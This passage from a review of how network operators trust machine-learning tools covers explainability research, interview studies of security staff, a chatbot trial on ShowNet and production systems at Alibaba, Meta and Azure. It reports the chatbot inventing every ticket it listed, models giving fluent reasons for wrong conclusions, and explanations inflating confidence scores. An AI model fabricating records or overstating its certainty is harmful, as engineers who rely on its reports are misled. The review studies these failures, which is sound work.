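Indecision is greatest for weights near 0.5 and zero for weights of 0 or 1. Engineers set λ₁ and λ₂ to control how many decisions Metis marks as important. A weight that stays high marks a decision the routing depends on. In one case, the software chose between two equally long paths, one of which crossed a badly congested link. Metis gave a weight of 0.878 to the link where the chosen path turned away from the congestion.

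A low weight suggests that a good alternative exists at that point. In 750 comparisons between two alternative paths, the weights indicated the faster one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This gives some help to an engineer who has to move a flow, but the engineer should still measure the result.

These experiments show that engineers can make a neural network smaller and easier to correct, but they do not test the claim about fear, because no operators took part. The readability of the trees is also debatable. A tree with 200 endpoints contains 199 questions, and Meng and colleagues printed only the top four layers. An engineer can trace any decision through such a tree but would struggle to keep the whole policy in mind.

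Researchers still design explanations for operators without involving many operators. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that predicts the error rate of an optical connection before engineers set it up. They used SHAP, a standard method, to calculate how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. They then gave these numbers, and others describing how pairs of inputs act together, to a language model that explained the prediction in plain words.

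Two senior researchers rated the explanations of 40 predictions. The explanations scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.77 for those from a simpler prompt. The researchers judged 97.5% of the explanations correct, compared with 96.3% for the simpler prompt, a difference of one rating in 80. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the SHAP numbers, even if the prediction itself was wrong. Both raters were experts in explaining models for optical networks, and an engineer on a night shift might have rated the explanations differently. *From Data to Deployment*, an October 2026 review of research on mobile networks, lists limited validation of explanations among recurring weaknesses.

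Explanations can also be useful without a person reading them. *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines the explanation for each decision before the network carries it out. The software stopped a significant share of the wrong decisions and still let most of the process run automatically.

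### Three things called distrust

People use the word "distrust" for three different reasons an engineer might refuse a model's advice to shut down a link that looks healthy. The model's last three warnings may have been wrong. The model may have a good record, but the engineer can't check this warning in the few minutes available. Or the engineer may believe the warning but expect to take the blame if shutting down the link causes an outage. A readable model directly addresses only the inability to check the warning.

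Five studies help to separate them. Two consist mainly of interviews with security staff. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, including seven managers, three security engineers and two analysts, about tools that classify files, traffic or other events as harmful or harmless. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, August 2026) reports interviews about language models with 25 people, all of whom had used one. They worked in the security operations centres of 17 organisations, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them.

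Two other studies followed people at work. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy security analysts use two tools during simulated attacks. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building a large demonstration network. In the fifth study, *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption*, Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues (2025), who had spent a year developing an analysis tool with the equipment maker Ericsson, surveyed 40 people.

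### Doubt that the tool is right

Mink and colleagues found that practitioners judged tools by five properties. For each property, the table shows how many of the 18 practitioners mentioned it as a reason for choosing a tool, and how many saw it as a weakness of machine learning or of hand-written rules.

| Property | Reason for choosing a tool | Weakness of machine learning | Weakness of rules |
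|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (correct classifications) | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Usability (including understandable output) | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| Efficiency | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Adaptability | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Resistance to attack | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Mink and colleagues concluded that limited effectiveness still held back adoption, although researchers usually blame usability. Equal numbers named effectiveness and usability in the first column, so those counts do not settle the matter. Practitioners gave stronger evidence when they described what would make them give up a tool. They called false alarms intolerable, and one manager said customers annoyed by them would throw a product out immediately. They were more forgiving of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool may catch them.

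When attacks are rare and a detector raises 10,000 false alarms a day, explaining each one would at best help analysts dismiss them faster.

Fourteen of the practitioners had used or designed a machine-learning tool, and ten combined machine learning with rules. They valued its ability to find patterns too subtle for anyone to write down, but six said it should not work alone. The practitioners objected mainly to replacing the rules.

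Three years later, the staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried more about missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most wanted language models to err on the side of raising alarms. An analyst can review and discard a false alarm, but if a model dismisses a real attack and the analyst trusts it, nobody investigates the attack. But the earlier interviews show that analysts stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

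Some doubts came from experience. One manager's language model repeatedly flagged the nightly backups as data theft because it had not been given the backup schedule, and large encrypted transfers at night look like theft without it. About half the participants blamed errors on such missing information rather than on the model. Sommer and Paxson had described the same difficulty with anomaly detectors in 2010. Thurner and colleagues caution, however, that security experts may misjudge why a language model fails.

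Nakamura and Eguchi measured how often people found a chatbot's answers helpful on ShowNet, a temporary network of about 700 devices that engineers build each year for the Interop Tokyo trade show. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could search the network's design documents, run commands on devices and read the tickets that recorded the engineers' tasks. The researchers blocked it from changing any configuration.

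Between 31 May and 13 June 2025, the engineers held 815 conversations with the chatbot and received 4,007 answers. They could mark an answer as helpful or faulty, but did so for only 389, or 9.7%. Of these ratings, 68.1% were positive.

| Group | People | Conversations | Rated answers | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations team leading the project | 27 | 199 | 125 | 71.2% |
| Junior engineers | 41 | 506 | 232 | 69.8% |
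| Equipment vendors' specialists | 37 | 110 | 32 | 43.8% |

Nakamura and Eguchi attribute the specialists' low ratings to a lack of preparation. The other two groups had heard an explanation of the chatbot, while the specialists had received only written slides, and some asked for things it could not do. One wanted the product name of a device, which the chatbot could not look up. But the specialists also knew their company's products better than the other groups did, so they may have noticed mistakes that a junior engineer would have missed. With only 32 ratings, the true share of helpful answers for this group could be from about 28% to 61%.

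The chatbot did best at checking the state of devices, where 77.0% of ratings were positive, compared with 58.7% for troubleshooting, which requires several steps of reasoning. In one failure, an engineer asked which links running a certain routing protocol had the wrong packet size limit. The chatbot tried to answer with a single command instead of first finding the links and then checking their limits. It also wrote instructions for the wrong operating system on a Cisco router. When it was asked for the tickets assigned to one organisation, every ticket it listed was invented.

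Of the 1,427 commands the chatbot ran, 213 failed because of syntax errors. These errors are fairly harmless, since the device rejects the command. An invented ticket is worse because it looks real until somebody searches for it. The failure rates are out of date, since there are now much stronger models than GPT-4.1. Engineers still have to find out which questions a chatbot has the information to answer.

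The ratings are also a rough measure of accuracy. People rated only one answer in ten, and a junior engineer may have found a wrong answer helpful. Several of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that only experts could reliably spot a language model's mistakes, although others expected junior staff to benefit most.

### Being unable to check an answer

The strongest support for the black-box explanation comes from interviews. Thirteen of the 18 people interviewed in 2023 found machine learning hard to use, and many of their complaints were about its unexplained output. One manager said that "ML for most people is like a check engine light," which shows that something is wrong but not what to do. One developer believed that statistical tools were less common than signatures because people could not explain them.

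Rules were usually easier to read than models, but a rule can be long, and the person reading an alert often didn't write the rule behind it. The same manager described staff tracking down a rule's author to ask what an alert meant. A researcher who had used both methods said that testing a new rule took much the same work as testing a model, since either way someone had to run it on old data and look for false alarms.

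Mink and colleagues then described four types of explanation. Sixteen of the 18 practitioners thought it would help to see similar past cases, and sixteen liked the idea of highlighting relevant events in the history of a file or computer. Fifteen approved of highlighting the features that influenced the decision, and fourteen wanted a confidence score. Two practitioners thought none of these would be enough.

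They had two uses in mind. Ten wanted to check whether the model was working correctly, which is what Metis and Trustee are designed for. Nine wanted to understand the attack itself. For that purpose, they asked for information such as:

- which addresses and ports to block to stop the attack from spreading;
- whether a similar attack had happened in the last few months, and how colleagues had responded;
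- who might be behind it and what damage to expect;
- a timeline of the affected users and events that they could search and filter.

Analysts can answer few of these questions from a list of influential features. For example, a model may have flagged a connection because of its average packet size, which an analyst cannot block. Practitioners also worried that explanations could overload them or lead them to dismiss a real attack. Many organisations have approved procedures, and a tool's recommended actions might contradict them.

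The Navy study shows that analysts can be unable to check a tool's results without doubting them. The analysts used Situ, a government tool that scored unusual network traffic, and a commercial product that scored files for signs of malware. They spent 75 minutes with each tool, watching for attacks on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses and describing their thoughts aloud. One analyst said that the malware scores seemed accurate but wanted to know why the tool rated a file as malicious. Others misunderstood how the tools calculated their scores, which led some to distrust the results and others to misuse them.

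Poor design added to the confusion in the commercial product, where several pages looked alike and analysts kept forgetting which one held the information they needed. On a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 out of 100 is average, Situ scored 65 and the commercial product 57. Oesch and colleagues considered these results stable, but leaving out a single analyst could move the commercial product's score to as low as 50 or as high as 63.5. The study is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

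The Ericsson study illustrates how a survey can lump together different kinds of distrust. Shahedi and colleagues built TMLL, which uses machine learning to analyse traces, the detailed records of what software does as it runs. They had expected complexity and manual work to be the main obstacles, but during the project they found that people also struggled to turn results into decisions, fit the analysis into their usual work and believe results they could not check.

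Of the survey's 40 respondents, 77.5% named quality and trust in results as a barrier to adoption, 75.0% named the expertise required and 55.0% named integration with existing tools. The first two figures differ by only one person. Shahedi and colleagues interpret the first as a demand for explanations, but "quality and trust" covers both results that are wrong and results that nobody can verify. The figure therefore doesn't distinguish respondents who had seen TMLL make mistakes from those who had not.

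In the same survey, 67.5% of respondents preferred partly automated analysis under their own control, while 20.0% preferred full automation. The preference for control fits the black-box explanation, but people may want control for other reasons, such as being responsible for the outcome. Shahedi and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and had an interest in finding support for their design.

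Language models complicate the black-box explanation because they can produce a fluent reason for any answer. Many of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources so they could verify its assessment of an incident. Others doubted this would help. One analyst had found that a model's source references were sometimes unreliable, and one engineer had noticed that a model could give sound reasons for a wrong conclusion. Such reasons would make people trust the answer more without making it more likely to be right. A decision tree that has replaced a neural network avoids this problem because the tree itself makes the decision.

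### Fear of blame

There is much less evidence about blame, because none of the five studies set out to measure it. The clearest evidence comes from the language-model interviews, where managers and security chiefs in particular asked who controlled the use of these models. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. This chief added that customers who lost their data to an attack would not care about the technology but would "want accountability."

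In the 2023 interviews, the developer who thought people avoided tools they could not explain was thinking of what happens after something goes wrong. A manager in the same interviews liked confidence scores partly because they made it easier to justify decisions to the executives answerable for risk. A score used this way protects the person who made the decision, whether or not it improves the decision.

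Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on user error, which gives some support to the fear. An engineer who reads that may reasonably hesitate to give an agent more access.

Some of the security staff also told Thurner and colleagues that analysts felt less personally accountable when they shared a decision with an AI system, and were then more likely to accept its answer without checking. A manager who fears blame may therefore refuse a tool that an analyst on the same team would rely on.

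The two trials provide little evidence about this problem. The Navy analysts defended a simulated network. ShowNet served real exhibitors and visitors, but the chatbot could not change anything on it. An engineer at a telecom carrier who lets a learned controller reroute a city's traffic takes a much greater personal risk.

Better explanations might help such an engineer defend a decision afterwards, but the employer would still have to decide who may approve a change and who answers for it. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that how automated a system is is a poor guide to how trustworthy it is, and ask under what conditions an operator can trust a system to change the network.

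### What people say and what they do

In the 2026 study, 24 of the 25 practitioners distrusted the companies that provide language models, yet 19 reported using public cloud models in their security work. One engineer who used language models every day admitted, "I don't fully understand LLMs". Nearly all the practitioners mentioned giving a model relevant documents as a way to reduce its errors, but only one reported doing this. A few admitted that they did not always check the models' answers.

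Participants used language models anyway, largely because they thought attackers and rival companies already did and their own organisations had little choice. A large international company had even let a language model automate part of its incident response, such as alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Evidently, people will adopt a black-box model when they expect a large benefit, though its being a black box may still affect which tasks they give it. Most participants were comfortable with language models writing reports and summarising threat news, but not with models making core security decisions.

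The interviews probably understate how much operators' behaviour differs from what they say. Thurner and colleagues note that participants may have concealed unauthorised use or exaggerated how carefully they checked answers. Their study also attracted people interested in language models and asked them to design an ideal workflow around one, although the interviewer then asked them to argue against that design. Mink and colleagues do not claim that their 18 interviews represent the profession.

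Usage records avoid some of these problems. On ShowNet, the junior engineers held about 12 conversations each with a chatbot, the operations team seven and the vendors' specialists three. But frequent use does not necessarily mean trust. Junior engineers mostly asked the chatbot to explain technologies and configurations, and the records do not show how often they checked an answer before acting on it.

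Who took part matters even more, because three of the five studies, with 49 participants in total, cover only security. Their participants look for rare events caused by opponents who try to hide, so their answers are mostly about false alarms and missed attacks. Engineers who forecast traffic or choose video quality have different concerns. In the Ericsson survey, 22 of the 40 respondents were software developers, ten were researchers or students, and none gave network engineering as their job. Only the ShowNet trial focused on people who build and run networks, and its chatbot could not change the networks.

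These studies therefore did not include the operators Meng and colleagues had in mind, who might put a neural network in charge of routing or video quality. None of the studies compared two similar groups using the same tool, one with explanations and one without, to see which group relied on it more sensibly. Thurner and colleagues propose a similar experiment for security staff. Senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and the researchers would vary whether the model showed its reasoning, sources or confidence.

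## Reports on learned systems in production

Several large companies have built learned tools for their production networks and published accounts of them. These accounts are the most direct evidence that such tools can move from research into daily use, but in most cases the people who built the tool also judged how well it works.

The fullest accounts come from three companies with very large networks. Alibaba Cloud uses BiAn, whose language models rank the devices most likely to have caused an incident. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, the framework Meta uses to build network-management tools from language models. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a major cloud provider's network. Malik works for Microsoft Azure Networking and credits its operations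 staff with building such systems.

The table also includes RAN Guardian, which looks for faults in the radio part of Deutsche Telekom's mobile network, and Cloudflare's Bot Management, the product involved in the November 2025 outage.

| System | Task | Who acts on the output | Main safeguard | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiAn | Finding the device that caused an incident | An engineer | The engineer checks the answer against monitoring data | Advisory use |
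| Confucius | Many network-management tasks | Engineers and existing management software | Network checks and tests for new errors | Differs between applications |
| Azure's agents | Repairing common faults | The agents | Limits on each action, health checks and rollback | Closed-loop use on low-risk actions |
| RAN Guardian | Predicting and correcting radio faults | The agents, except for critical changes | Human approval of critical changes | Closed-loop use on low-risk actions |
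| Bot Management | Telling people from programs | Software, if a website owner blocks by score | The owner chooses how to use the score | Closed-loop use within each owner's limits |

Confucius, a language-model framework used at Meta, has been in operation for two years, and staff have connected more than 60 applications to it. It breaks each job into a directed acyclic graph of steps and retrieves stored information that the language model lacks. The number of applications suggests that engineers find the framework useful, but it does not measure the effect on the network, because a rarely used application counts the same as one that prevents outages.

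### One incident at Alibaba Cloud

In January 2025, Alibaba Cloud's network connected 87 data centres in 29 regions. Wang and colleagues report that an average incident comes with 26 megabytes of alerts, and some with more than a gigabyte. Finding the cause often takes more than ten minutes, longer than the company's service agreements allow.

The log of one incident shows why. B2 and B3 are neighbouring routers, both connected to a third router, A1.

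| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:08:08 | Monitoring software detects heavy packet loss in a data centre |
| 01:10:06 | It reports that the link between B2 and A1 keeps failing and recovering, and notifies the on-call engineers |
| 01:11:55 to 01:14:01 | Three more reports arrive, one about B3's link to A1 and one that B2 does not respond |
| 01:15:50 | Engineers suspect a recent service update |
| 01:18:11 | They rule out the update |
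| 01:23:00 | More engineers join |
| 01:26:47 | They identify B2 as the likely cause |
| 01:28:15 | A test confirms it |
| 01:30:28 | They finish isolating B2 from the network |

The incident lasted 22 minutes, and the engineers took nearly 19 of them to identify a suspected source. B2's neighbours were also raising alarms, so the alerts alone did not make the source obvious.

BiAn was not yet in service that night, so the team later replayed the alerts through it. It handles an incident in six steps:

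1. The monitoring system selects the six devices with the most alerts.
2. A small language model summarises what each of 11 monitoring tools recorded about each device.
3. Another small model checks each device for seven kinds of anomaly, such as congestion or an unstable link, following procedures that Alibaba's engineers wrote.
4. A larger model gives each device a score for how likely it is to be the cause. The scores add up to 1. If one device clearly stands out, BiAn stops here.
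5. Otherwise, BiAn drops the least suspicious devices. The larger model scores the others again, this time with a map of their connections and the order of events.
6. An engineer receives the ranking, with reasons and links to the data, and decides what to do.

BiAn uses the entropy of the scores to decide whether a device stands out:

- entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the score of device i.

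Entropy is high when the scores are close together. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.40, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.09 have an entropy of about 1.28, which is above Alibaba's threshold of 0.75, so BiAn would continue to step 5. Scores of 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06 have an entropy of about 0.55, so it would stop. Stopping early on clear cases cut processing time by 30% and lowered accuracy by only 0.5%.

A language model may give different scores each time it runs, so BiAn repeats step 5 three times and averages the ranks instead of the scores. Suppose two devices score 0.6 and 0.3 in the first run, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.2 and 0.7 in the third. The second device has the higher average score because of one unusual run, but the first device has the better average rank because it came first in the other two.

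In the replay, BiAn found four anomalies on B2 and three on B3, and ranked B2 first after 28 seconds. Engineers received the last of the four reports at 01:14:01. If BiAn had needed all four, its answer would have arrived at about 01:14:30, still 12 minutes before the engineers reached the same conclusion. The engineers would still have had to confirm the answer, especially since B3 ranked close behind.

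Wang and colleagues also describe incidents that BiAn handled live. In one, two routers had equal scores after step 4 because both had unstable links and had lost traffic. The map of connections pointed to one of them. Within three minutes, the engineers had taken more measurements and found that a line card, a replaceable part that holds some of the router's ports, had failed.

### What Alibaba's comparison measured

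The team also ran a comparison during BiAn's ten months in service, because individual incidents may be favourable examples. While the on-call engineers dealt with an incident, two colleagues investigated it separately. One used BiAn, and the other used a version of RCACopilot, a tool that names only the general category of the cause. Engineers with BiAn found the cause in 20.5% less time than engineers without a tool, and in 55.2% less time in high-risk incidents. The repair took about another two minutes in either case.

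Wang and colleagues tried to match the engineers' expertise but did not assign them at random, and they do not say how many incidents the comparison covered. The person using BiAn may also have had an easier job. As the log shows, on-call engineers have to inform other departments and coordinate with colleagues while they investigate, but an observer can concentrate on the diagnosis. Part of the time saved may therefore not be due to BiAn.

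BiAn is least accurate on the incidents where engineers need the most help. In the test on 357 past incidents, it ranked the right device first in 95.7% of those that engineers had solved within a minute and in nearly 92.9% of those that took one to five minutes. It was even less accurate on longer ones, and its accuracy fell below 90% on high-risk incidents. Simply choosing the device with the most alerts gave the wrong answer in every incident that had taken engineers more than five minutes, so BiAn could still be a large improvement there.

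The engineers also rated BiAn's explanations for high-risk incidents and mostly found them somewhat or very helpful, sometimes even when BiAn had ranked the wrong device first. Asking the model for explanations did not make it more accurate, but it did make the scores more decisive, for example turning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An engineer who takes a score of 0.7 as a sign of reliability may therefore trust an explained answer more than its accuracy justifies.

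Replacing Alibaba's own Qwen model in BiAn with four others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave accuracies between 93.2% and 95.7%. BiAn's fixed sequence of steps therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model. In an early version, the team let the language models plan their own analysis, but the models repeated actions or failed to finish. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at long tasks, but a fixed sequence still lets engineers know what the tool will examine.

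BiAn's design also limits what it can diagnose. It assumes that one device is at fault, does not yet cover link faults, and cannot help if a device drops packets without raising an alert. Wang and colleagues place Microsoft's Scouts, an older system (2020) for sending each incident to the right team, among tools that narrow the search but cannot identify the faulty device.

### Agents that repair faults at Azure

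The system that Malik describes also carries out the repair. When a switch starts dropping packets, for example, an intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle that kind of problem. A planning agent identifies the likely cause and chooses a repair from playbooks that the system has compiled by recording how engineers solved similar incidents. An execution agent saves the switch's configuration and applies the repair. A verification agent then checks the switch and restores the old configuration if the repair has not worked.

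Before the repair, other software checks which customers a mistake would affect, whether the remaining equipment could carry the traffic, and whether other work is under way nearby. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the action and calls an engineer. Google's CAPA applies similar checks to changes planned by conventional software.

The agents gain authority in stages. At first they only suggest actions. They then act with prior approval, later act on their own while people review the results, and finally handle approved categories of incident without human involvement. A further level would let them revise their own procedures. An agent moves up after a sustained period of good results, and software moves it down if too many of its repairs in a category fail.

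A second paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, August 2026), gives figures from an 18-month transition in a network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. By the end, agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without help, and the average time to resolve one had fallen from 10.2 hours to five minutes. The agents went from handling 12 categories of incident to 47 in six months. None of their actions caused an incident in the two most severe classes.

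The 96.6% depends on which incidents qualify, and Malik does not say how many do. If 300 of the 3,000 daily incidents qualify, the agents resolve about 10% of all incidents, and if 2,400 qualify, they resolve about 77%. The intake agent can also raise the percentage by passing difficult cases to people.

The fall in resolution time does not show how much AI contributed either. Before the transition, engineers had only partly automated about 60% of their written procedures, so much of the 10.2 hours may have been spent waiting for a person. Ordinary rules could have removed some of that delay, as they do for most anomalies at Alibaba.

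The safety record is encouraging but short, because the agents had authority to act for at most 11 of the 18 months. At 95% confidence, 11 months without a severe incident is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every four months. According to the June paper, up to 5% of the agents' repairs were unnecessary, though customers noticed none of them. This suggests that the limits and the spare equipment prevented harm when the agents' judgement was wrong.

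Outside researchers have found weaker results when language models devise repairs themselves. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty networks. The models often restored part of the service but rarely fixed everything, and they frequently introduced new faults. They did worse on larger networks and longer configurations. Giving them the entire network's configuration almost always worked better than giving them only the faulty files, presumably because a repair has to work with the surrounding devices.

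These results, from April 2026, are consistent with Malik's. Azure's agents apply known repairs to frequent faults and check the outcome, while a model in the benchmark has to find a solution for an unfamiliar network. Newer models may also score higher. But an operator cannot expect Azure's success rate from a language model without the playbooks and checks.

### What the successful tools share

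At Alibaba, conventional rules repair routine faults, and language models help with the difficult ones, where an engineer makes the decision. Microsoft took the opposite approach at Azure, where agents started with the routine faults and engineers kept the difficult ones. Malik recommends starting with routine faults because frequent, simple incidents provide plenty of data and mistakes in them do little harm.

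Both arrangements limit the harm an error can do. If BiAn ranks the wrong router first, an engineer loses a few minutes and may find the right one ranked second. If an Azure agent restarts a healthy switch, other switches should carry the traffic. Neither company lets a model make an unusual change to a shared part of the network without human approval.

The companies also had advantages that most operators lack. They own the network, the monitoring data and the tool, and the developers can talk to the engineers who use it. Alibaba put BiAn's output in the platform that on-call engineers already had open, and most of them became proficient with it after a few real incidents. A vendor selling to many carriers would have to adapt its tool to each carrier's alerts and procedures.

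None of these tools required operators to discard the systems they already had. BiAn reads alerts from older monitoring tools, and Confucius works with Meta's existing management software and network checks. Engineers had designed Azure's alerts for people to read, so Azure had to spend three months reorganising them before it could train the models effectively.

### How trust came to rank as the hardest barrier

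In the August paper, Malik names four barriers to giving AI more authority: lack of trust, the difficulty of writing down what engineers know, the design of safety limits, and resistance from staff who fear for their jobs or skills. Malik ranks trust as the hardest, citing only "production experience", apparently without a survey, scoring scale or comparison with other companies.

The paper's ranking is inconsistent. A later heading calls knowledge encoding, which means converting engineers' experience into instructions that software can follow, "the hardest problem". The two statements might refer to different stages. Malik says the main difficulty was poor-quality alerts when Azure introduced AI recommendations, and trust when the agents were to act without approval. An operator that has not yet organised its data would therefore probably meet other obstacles first.

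Malik also writes that organisations treat human errors as opportunities to learn and AI errors as failures of the system. The paper gives no examples or counts, and other evidence is mixed. People quickly suspected AI in the outages of November 2026, but Amazon blamed a person for the Kiro outage.

Operators may also be right to judge a model's mistakes more harshly than an engineer's. An engineer who misreads an alert usually makes one bad change, while a flawed model may repeat the mistake on every device with that alert. Staff can ask the engineer what went wrong and have some confidence that the engineer will remember it. To correct a model, an operator may need to change the model, its instructions or its limits, and then retest the whole system.

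Managers at Azure who were reluctant to allow autonomous repairs were likewise responding to a real error rate as well as to a lack of trust. While the AI only made recommendations, 94% of them were correct, which at 300 a day means 18 wrong ones. Malik's group needed extensive demonstrations and a detailed safety analysis to get approval for the software to carry out repairs itself. The group also argues that stronger safety limits speed up adoption, which supports this reading.

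### How much authority carriers give agents

Telecom carriers have been more cautious in public. In November 2026, Pearce wrote that carriers were using agents to analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions, and that they aimed in the longer term for decisions and actions without human intervention. Opensignal (2026) had similarly reported in March, after the industry's main trade show, that companies were advertising "AI-native" networks but most deployments were still supervised and confined to one part of the network.

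*Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, July 2026) reports that the company's work with OpenAI has moved from pilot to production, including in network automation. TelcoTitans, in promotional material for an industry report, describes RAN Guardian as predicting anomalies and correcting them in real time on live 5G networks. Analysys Mason's *Operators will progress from GenAI-based agents to agentic AI systems* is more guarded, listing Deutsche Telekom among the companies that "claim to be operationalising" such systems.

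The company also requires human approval for critical changes, so RAN Guardian presumably makes only minor corrections automatically. Outsiders can't judge how much authority the agents have without knowing which changes the company considers critical. If the agents can reset one antenna but need approval to change the power of a hundred, they have far less freedom than the phrase "live 5G networks" suggests.

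Rudolf Strijkers, a lead architect at Swisscom, told TahawulTech that the company used agents only "in very restricted cases", and expected an agent with free access to the network to misbehave like a slightly naughty child. Fierce Network's *Telco automation and autonomy are not the same thing* (2026) reports that T-Mobile is automating to give customers particular benefits and is not pursuing full autonomy in every part of its network.

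Cathal Kennedy, Telenor's acting group technology chief, would like a network that runs like an automated car factory with only 20 employees. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* says this will probably remain a dream and that old systems are holding automation back. Many carriers have working software that nobody wants to disturb. This barrier differs from distrust of AI because it would also delay a new tool based entirely on hand-written rules.

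Equipment makers have their own reasons for caution. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung say that carriers must stay in charge and set the policies, permissions and audit trails. Carriers would then probably also take much of the blame if an agent caused an outage. Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker told TahawulTech that operators could not yet let agents work on critical parts of the network, because fixing one problem might create ten others. The configuration benchmark gives that worry some support.

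Most reports on learned systems in production are remarks carriers made to journalists or at conferences, where they may want to appear modern to investors and careful to customers. The remarks show what carriers are willing to say about their agents' authority, but logs of the agents' actions would be much better evidence of that authority.

### The case that the gap is overstated

Researchers may underestimate how much operators already use machine learning. Cloudflare's model scores requests to websites worldwide, and learned controllers have set Wi-Fi channels on a campus and video quality in a live test at Facebook. These tools act on live traffic without human approval, which critics say operators will not allow.

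Much of this use is also hard to see. Describing an attack filter in detail helps attackers avoid it, and a company with a better video player has little reason to explain it to competitors. Cloudflare published how its model gets its data because a failure had taken customers offline. Learned tools can also be hard to recognise as machine learning once they are built into ordinary software. Facebook's engineers, for example, turned a neural network into a formula with three numbers for their video player.

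Even companies that publish do so late. Confucius had been running for two years when Meta's paper appeared in August 2025, so a literature search in 2024 would have missed it. Alibaba's developers had worked on BiAn for much longer than its ten months in service. Researchers may also search for the wrong kind of system. If they look for neural networks that control routing, they will overlook a simple classifier inside a commercial firewall, although the classifier may process more traffic than any research prototype.

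These reports are good evidence against the claim that operators do not use machine learning, but weaker evidence against the claim that they rarely let it control important shared functions. Mistakes in choosing video quality or Wi-Fi channels usually affect few people at once. Cloudflare's scores affect far more people, but each website owner decides what to do with them. Most of these systems are used where errors do the least harm or where somebody else sets the limits, which fits the explanation that operators hold back because of the harm errors can do.

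None of the five systems in the table has unrestricted authority over a network. Similarly, only 6% of carriers in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* reported having a highly autonomous network. There could be unrestricted controllers that nobody has written about, but the possibility of secrecy is no basis for estimating how many.

Secrecy also makes the published results look better than the typical deployment. Suppose 50 operators each test a tool that has no effect, and their measurements vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About eight will measure an improvement of more than 10 points. If only those eight publish, the published results will show an average improvement of about 15 points.

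Nobody knows how strong this effect is for network tools. Alibaba's 55.2% saving in high-risk incidents is large, but the comparison may have included few such incidents, and large differences arise by chance more often in small samples. Alibaba and Microsoft employees also chose the measures, and only they had access to the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with a different baseline or a stricter definition of success.

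Some of the missing reports would probably describe failures. A company may have good reasons not to describe a useful attack filter, but it has even less reason to write a paper about a learned controller that it switched off after three disappointing months. The accounts from Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft all concern tools that were still in use when their developers described them.

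## How many operators use learned tools: literature counts and surveys

Accounts from a handful of large companies can't show how common learned tools are. To estimate that, researchers can count how many published methods have reached a live network, and analysts can ask operators what they use. The two approaches give very different impressions, mostly because they count different things.

### Published methods that reached a live network

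The most detailed count covers research on mobile networks. Kabeer, Nordin and Lau (2026), in *From Data to Deployment*, searched four databases in June 2026 for studies that used data to improve them, and found 893 records. They narrowed these to 251 English-language journal articles published since 2022, then to 103 after reading titles and abstracts, and to 72 after reading the full texts. A study of prediction qualified only if it named a decision that the prediction would inform, such as which cell a phone should join.

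They then recorded the most realistic setting in which each study had tested its method:

| Setting | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of data collected earlier | 45 | 62.5% |
| Replay of recordings, or emulation | 7 | 9.7% |
| Simulation | 11 | 15.3% |
| Physical experiment | 9 | 12.5% |
| Sustained live control | 0 | 0% |

Sustained live control meant that the method repeatedly acted on a production network by itself, while the researchers monitored the effect on service and documented how to recover from a failure. This strict definition excludes advisory tools, however many engineers rely on them. Even if the 72 studies were a random sample, finding none that met the definition would be compatible with a true share of up to about 4%.

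Seven of the nine physical experiments acted on real equipment, and four measured how the network performed afterwards. In one of the four, modified phones used a model to help choose their cells, and the researchers measured how long the phones took to connect and how much capacity the network had. In another, a controller divided a test network's capacity between groups of users and achieved nearly four times the throughput of an equal split.

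Studies did not rank higher on the scale just because they had access to an operator's records. The drift study co-written by Verizon employees is evidently one of the 45 offline analyses, and its forecasts changed nothing on the network.

Few studies checked whether their results would hold elsewhere. Only six tested their method on a different site, dataset or platform, and only four reported separating training and test data by time or place. Kabeer and colleagues counted a check only if the paper stated it explicitly, so the true numbers may be higher. Much of the data was also old. Ten of the 14 studies that forecast traffic used Telecom Italia records from 2013 and 2014, several years before the first commercial 5G networks. One study of privacy-preserving training tested its method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

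The review proposes a six-part checklist for readiness, with no overall score, and reports how many studies supplied the evidence for each part. Of the 72 studies, 58 described where their data came from, but only 12 measured how their model ran on the intended workload, and four reported the network's performance after an action.

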